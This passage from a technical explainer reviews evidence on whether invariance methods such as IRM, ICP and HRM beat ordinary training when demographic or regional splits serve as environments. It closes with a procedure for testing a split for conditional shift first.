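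With enough pooled records, a flexible model learns the forecast that is best in every cell. That forecast already meets IRM's requirement, so IRM and ERM end up with the same model. If IRM does no better than ERM on the team's eight cells, the team has learned little about IRM. Its model can also do well on an excluded cell without having faced an unstable relationship.

ICP can still use such cells to some extent, because a shift in the causes helps it reject sets of inputs that omit a cause. But ICP cannot use these cells to reject the full set of inputs, even if that set contains consequences of the outcome.

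### Relative regret

The main evidence that demographic splits behave this way comes from a 2023 benchmark study by Liu and colleagues. They took five datasets often used to compare demographic groups, trained a model on the largest group in each and tested it on the smallest. In Adult, a dataset of census records on income, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The other four datasets were a health survey, criminal-justice records and two newer census tasks.

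They measured the result by relative regret. If $f_P$ is the best model for the training group $P$ and $Q$ is the test group, then

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{E_Q[\ell(Y, f_P(X))]}{\min_{f} E_Q[\ell(Y, f(X))]} - 1,$$

where $\ell$ counts wrong yes-or-no forecasts and the minimum is the lowest error that a model of the same type could reach on $Q$. If the men's model is wrong about 12% of the women and the best possible model is wrong about 10%, the relative regret is 20%. Unlike a simple drop in accuracy, this measure allows for a test group that is hard to predict.

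Liu and colleagues call all five values small, on a chart whose scale runs to 200%. They infer that the outcome depends on the inputs in much the same way across these demographic groups, so they built their own benchmark mainly from differences in place and time. The next table gives the fall in accuracy for seven of the benchmark's settings, and the share of each fall that the decomposition method of Cai and colleagues attributes to conditional shift.

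| Training data → test data | Outcome | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% |
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Moved house | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% |
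| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger → older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

A large conditional shift can occur with little change in the demographic mix, as it does between California and Puerto Rico. White men make up 33% of the Californian records and 35% of the Puerto Rican ones, and non-white women make up 18% and 15%. But 41% of the Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the inputs, the fall in accuracy between the two shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no clear difference to the fall between California and South Dakota, where language presumably matters less.

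Liu and colleagues built the setting in the last row of the table to have no conditional shift, so it is not direct evidence that age splits produce only covariate shift. They resampled Californians so that younger people made up 80% of one set and 20% of the other, with the cutoff at age 25. Age is also one of the inputs, so we cannot tell from the 0% whether education raises income as much at 22 as at 60. The same limit applies to the model that Cai and colleagues trained on people aged 25 or under.

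The five small values are also weaker evidence than they seem, because relative regret based on wrong forecasts rises above zero only if the best yes-or-no forecast changes for somebody. In the first section's example of pure conditional shift, high blood pressure carries a 20% risk of a heart attack in men and 12.5% in women. The best yes-or-no forecast is "no heart attack" for everyone, so the relative regret is zero, although the men's model overstates these women's risk by more than half. Even with squared error, the relative regret is only 4%.

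Relative regret also depends on which groups are compared. In the earlier example, the slope of the laboratory value $X_2$ falls with age. Using squared error, a model fitted to the men has a relative regret of 0% on the women, while one fitted to the three youngest quarters has a relative regret of 328% on the oldest. None of the five demographic tests held out an age group, so they support the objection for sex and race but don't show whether it holds for age. The smallest group may also have too few records to find its best model, which would make the estimated minimum error too high and the relative regret too low.

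### Results in favour of invariance methods

Two studies report that invariance methods do better on demographic environments, both of them using Adult. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, propose a method of the same name (HRM) that finds its own environments. It repeats two stages:

1. Cluster the records by how the outcome depends on the inputs that currently look unstable.
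2. Treat the clusters as environments, and train a model together with a mask that switches inputs on or off. The training minimizes

$$\text{average error} + \lambda\, \operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta R^e)\big),$$

where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$ and $\theta$ are the model's weights. The penalty is large when different environments would push the weights in different directions. The inputs that the mask switches off go back to the first stage.

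*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* divided Adult into ten environments by sex and race. It trained each method on 693 people from one environment and 200 from another, then measured the error rate in all ten. The methods included ERM, a form of distributionally robust optimization, IRM with the true environment labels, and the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. The paper's own method, HRM, had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments across this task and two others, on car insurance and house prices. IRM also did better than ERM.

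This is evidence, but from an unusual setting. Adult has almost 49,000 records, and a model trained on 893 of them may rely on chance patterns that would disappear in a larger sample. A method that switches inputs off can help in a small sample just because it leaves fewer weights to estimate. The baselines also omit boosted decision trees, which are usually hard to beat on this kind of data. The measured error is imprecise for the rarest combinations of sex and race. With 200 people and a true error rate of 10%, its standard error is 2.1 percentage points.

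HRM also beat IRM even though IRM had the true sex and race labels. If that result holds up, demographic cells were not the most useful way to divide these records. In the car insurance task, the shift was certainly conditional, because the researchers selected records so that the relationship between sex and buying insurance reversed between training and test.

The later study, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025), uses four environments defined by sex and race. Wang, Lai and Zhong trained on two thirds of the Black men and two thirds of the non-Black women, then tested on the rest of those two groups and on Black women and non-Black men. Sex and race were not among the inputs. In ordinary IRM, a person has to choose the strength of the penalty. In their method, a second network sets it and is trained to maximize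 the penalty, while the main model is trained to minimize the total loss.

| Method | Source of the environments | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* | Inferred | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| ZIN | Inferred from age, education, hours worked and three other columns | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| IRM | Sex and race | 82.6% | 80.5% |
| Best version of the new method | Sex and race | 84.4% | 82.0% |

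The new method gains 1.8 points on average over IRM, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 points over ten runs. But the comparison does not include ERM, so it is unclear whether any of these methods improves on ordinary training. In the same table, IRM with the sex and race labels did about as well as ZIN, which inferred its environments from other columns, so the labels seem to have added little.

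### Results against

Zhang and colleagues tested seven invariance and related methods against ERM on forecasts of death in intensive care, with regions of the United States as environments. They removed patients from the data until gender predicted death very differently in different regions:

| Region | Used for | Deaths among men | Deaths among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 80% | 5% |
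| West | Training | 70% | 10% |
| Northeast | Training | 60% | 15% |
| South | Test | 10% | 50% |

ERM's c-statistic in the South was 0.766 without gender as an input and 0.652 with it. IRM's fell from 0.760 to 0.648, and the highest score among the seven methods fell from 0.782 to 0.657. These scores come from models whose settings were chosen on the training regions. Choosing the settings on a separate group of patients, among whom men and women died equally often, raised most of the scores for models that used gender. The highest was then 0.718, compared with 0.689 for ERM, a difference no larger than the standard deviation of the highest score.

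Gender is the spurious input here, not the feature that separates the environments, so the experiment does not directly test demographic subgroups as environments. It does show that the methods can fail even when the conditional shift is enormous, so small shifts can't be the whole explanation for disappointing results. One reason for the failure may be that gender predicted death in the same direction in all three training regions, which made it a useful predictor in all the training data.

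Zhang and colleagues found gains only with a more extreme disturbance. They gave the model a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the training regions and for 90% in the South. ERM then scored 0.305, well below chance. The best method scored 0.400, but ERM without the copy scored 0.879.

Like demographic splits, having patients from different hospitals does not guarantee informative environments. In the unmodified regional data, a model trained on the other regions had a c-statistic of 0.879 in the South, and one that also trained on southern patients had 0.878. There was no shift worth correcting, and strengthening the invariance penalty made the forecasts worse.

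In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on a larger benchmark of 15 tasks and found that none consistently did better than ordinary boosted trees. Methods designed for robustness tended to show smaller gaps between familiar and unfamiliar groups, but mostly because they did worse on the familiar groups, so a small gap is a poor reason to prefer a model.

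Only ten of the tasks have more than one training group, so IRM and similar methods can't be trained on the other five. Those five include predicting childhood lead exposure split by poverty, high blood pressure split by body mass index, and public health insurance coverage split by disability. Training on men alone has the same limitation because it also provides only one group.

Only one task in the benchmark splits the data by race, and none splits it by age or sex. In that task, which forecasts diabetes, the accuracy of the best boosted trees fell by 4.5 percentage points on the held-out racial groups. The drop was 34.5 points for pupils at unfamiliar schools and 1.3 points for income in an unfamiliar region, so the drop for the racial split was neither the largest nor the smallest. Gardner and colleagues kept only datasets with a statistically significant gap, so the benchmark cannot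 show how often demographic splits produce no gap.

Across the tasks, the gap was larger where the outcome's overall frequency changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The gap had no clear relation to the measures of covariate or conditional shift. This doesn't settle the objection, because either kind of shift can change how common the outcome is. In the first section's example, the women's heart attack rate is 9.5% under both kinds of shift.

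Nastl and Hardt used 14 of these tasks and two others to test the idea behind invariance methods that models built on causes should transfer better to new settings. They used earlier research to sort each task's inputs into causes, possible causes and consequences of the outcome. For diabetes, the clear causes were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The possible causes also included diet, weight, exercise and other inputs that diabetes may itself influence.

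In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were at least as accurate as models that used only causes, on both familiar and unfamiliar groups, allowing for sampling error. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy on unfamiliar groups in all five tasks that had such inputs. Nastl and Hardt also trained IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training groups, and none improved on ordinary models that used the possible causes. ICP identified a cause in only one of the six tasks it was run on.

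This result is partly due to the datasets having few clear causes. With four or five inputs, the models often predicted only the more common outcome, as happened in seven tasks. But models using the larger sets of possible causes also did worse than models using all the inputs, which is harder to explain by a shortage of clear causes.

In the diabetes task, high blood pressure and heart disease are consequences of diabetes, and they may accompany it in much the same way in every racial group. If so, using them as features would improve predictions for every group in the survey but could still cause errors at a clinic that records heart disease differently. A split by race would not reveal that weakness because the relationship would vary little between the groups, just as a split by sex missed the laboratory value whose meaning changed with age.

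### Two explanations for the same result

If ordinary training does as well as invariance methods on demographic environments, this may be because people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Reddy and colleagues explain results like those of Nastl and Hardt in nearly the opposite way. They argue that conditional shifts are common in such data but come from unrecorded causes that differ between environments, so there may be no set of recorded inputs that has the same relation to the outcome in every environment.

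Consequences of the outcome can help for the same reason. Like the extra input in Zuo and Wang's simulation, they can substitute for a missing cause. For example, a diabetes survey might record heart disease but not physical inactivity, and heart disease gives some information about inactivity. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a good model may need to learn relationships specific to each environment as well as those common to all. Slavutsky and Blei's hospitals, which use different criteria for pneumonia, are another reason to model the environment explicitly instead of trying to remove its influence.

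Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory either, but they argue that its assumptions rarely hold in ordinary tabular data. In their simulations, causal inputs give better predictions only when the shift is strong. They also note that social scientists seldom expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching much more in Tennessee than in California. They suggest forecasting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and forecasting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system, as more promising tests of causal methods.

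The two explanations can hold for different splits. The five small values of relative regret are evidence for the first explanation for sex and race, at least for yes-or-no forecasts. The shift between California and Puerto Rico fits the second, since recording one more input removed most of it. An invariance method needs a case between these two, where one input's relationship with the outcome changes between cells and the relationships of other recorded inputs do not.

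### A check before relying on a split

The team can find out which situation it is in before it trains any invariance method. Reddy and colleagues measure conditional shift by

$$I(Y; E \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, E),$$

where $E$ is the environment and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. The difference is zero if knowing a person's cell adds nothing to knowing the person's inputs. The team could estimate it as follows:

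1. Leave age and gender out of the inputs, so that people in different cells can have the same values.
2. Fit one model to the inputs alone and another to the inputs and the cell label, letting the weight of each input vary between cells.
3. Compare their log loss on people whom neither model has seen. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
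4. Simulate new outcomes from the first model's forecasts, which ignore the cells, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. This shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

In the example of pure conditional shift, the log loss is 0.346 without the cell label and 0.343 with it. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a standard likelihood-ratio test would detect this small difference in about nine samples out of ten. The team should therefore compare the difference with the simulated differences rather than judge it by its size alone.

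If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the team can look for the people who account for it. Liu and colleagues fit one model of the outcome in each of two groups, weighting each model towards inputs that are common in both groups. They then fit a small decision tree to the gap between the two models' predictions. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people who worked 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records of such people to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones. They warn that boosted trees easily overfit when the second group is small, and a cell with 15 heart attacks is certainly small.

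If the cells do not differ, IRM with these labels has nothing to remove. If they do, the team can repeat the check with fewer inputs. IRM may help if the difference disappears for some smaller set of inputs that still forecasts well, as it does in the age example when the team drops $X_2$ and keeps $X_1$. If the difference remains for every set that forecasts well, age or gender probably affects the outcome directly or through something nobody recorded. The team would then do better to record the missing cause or let the model's weights differ between cells.
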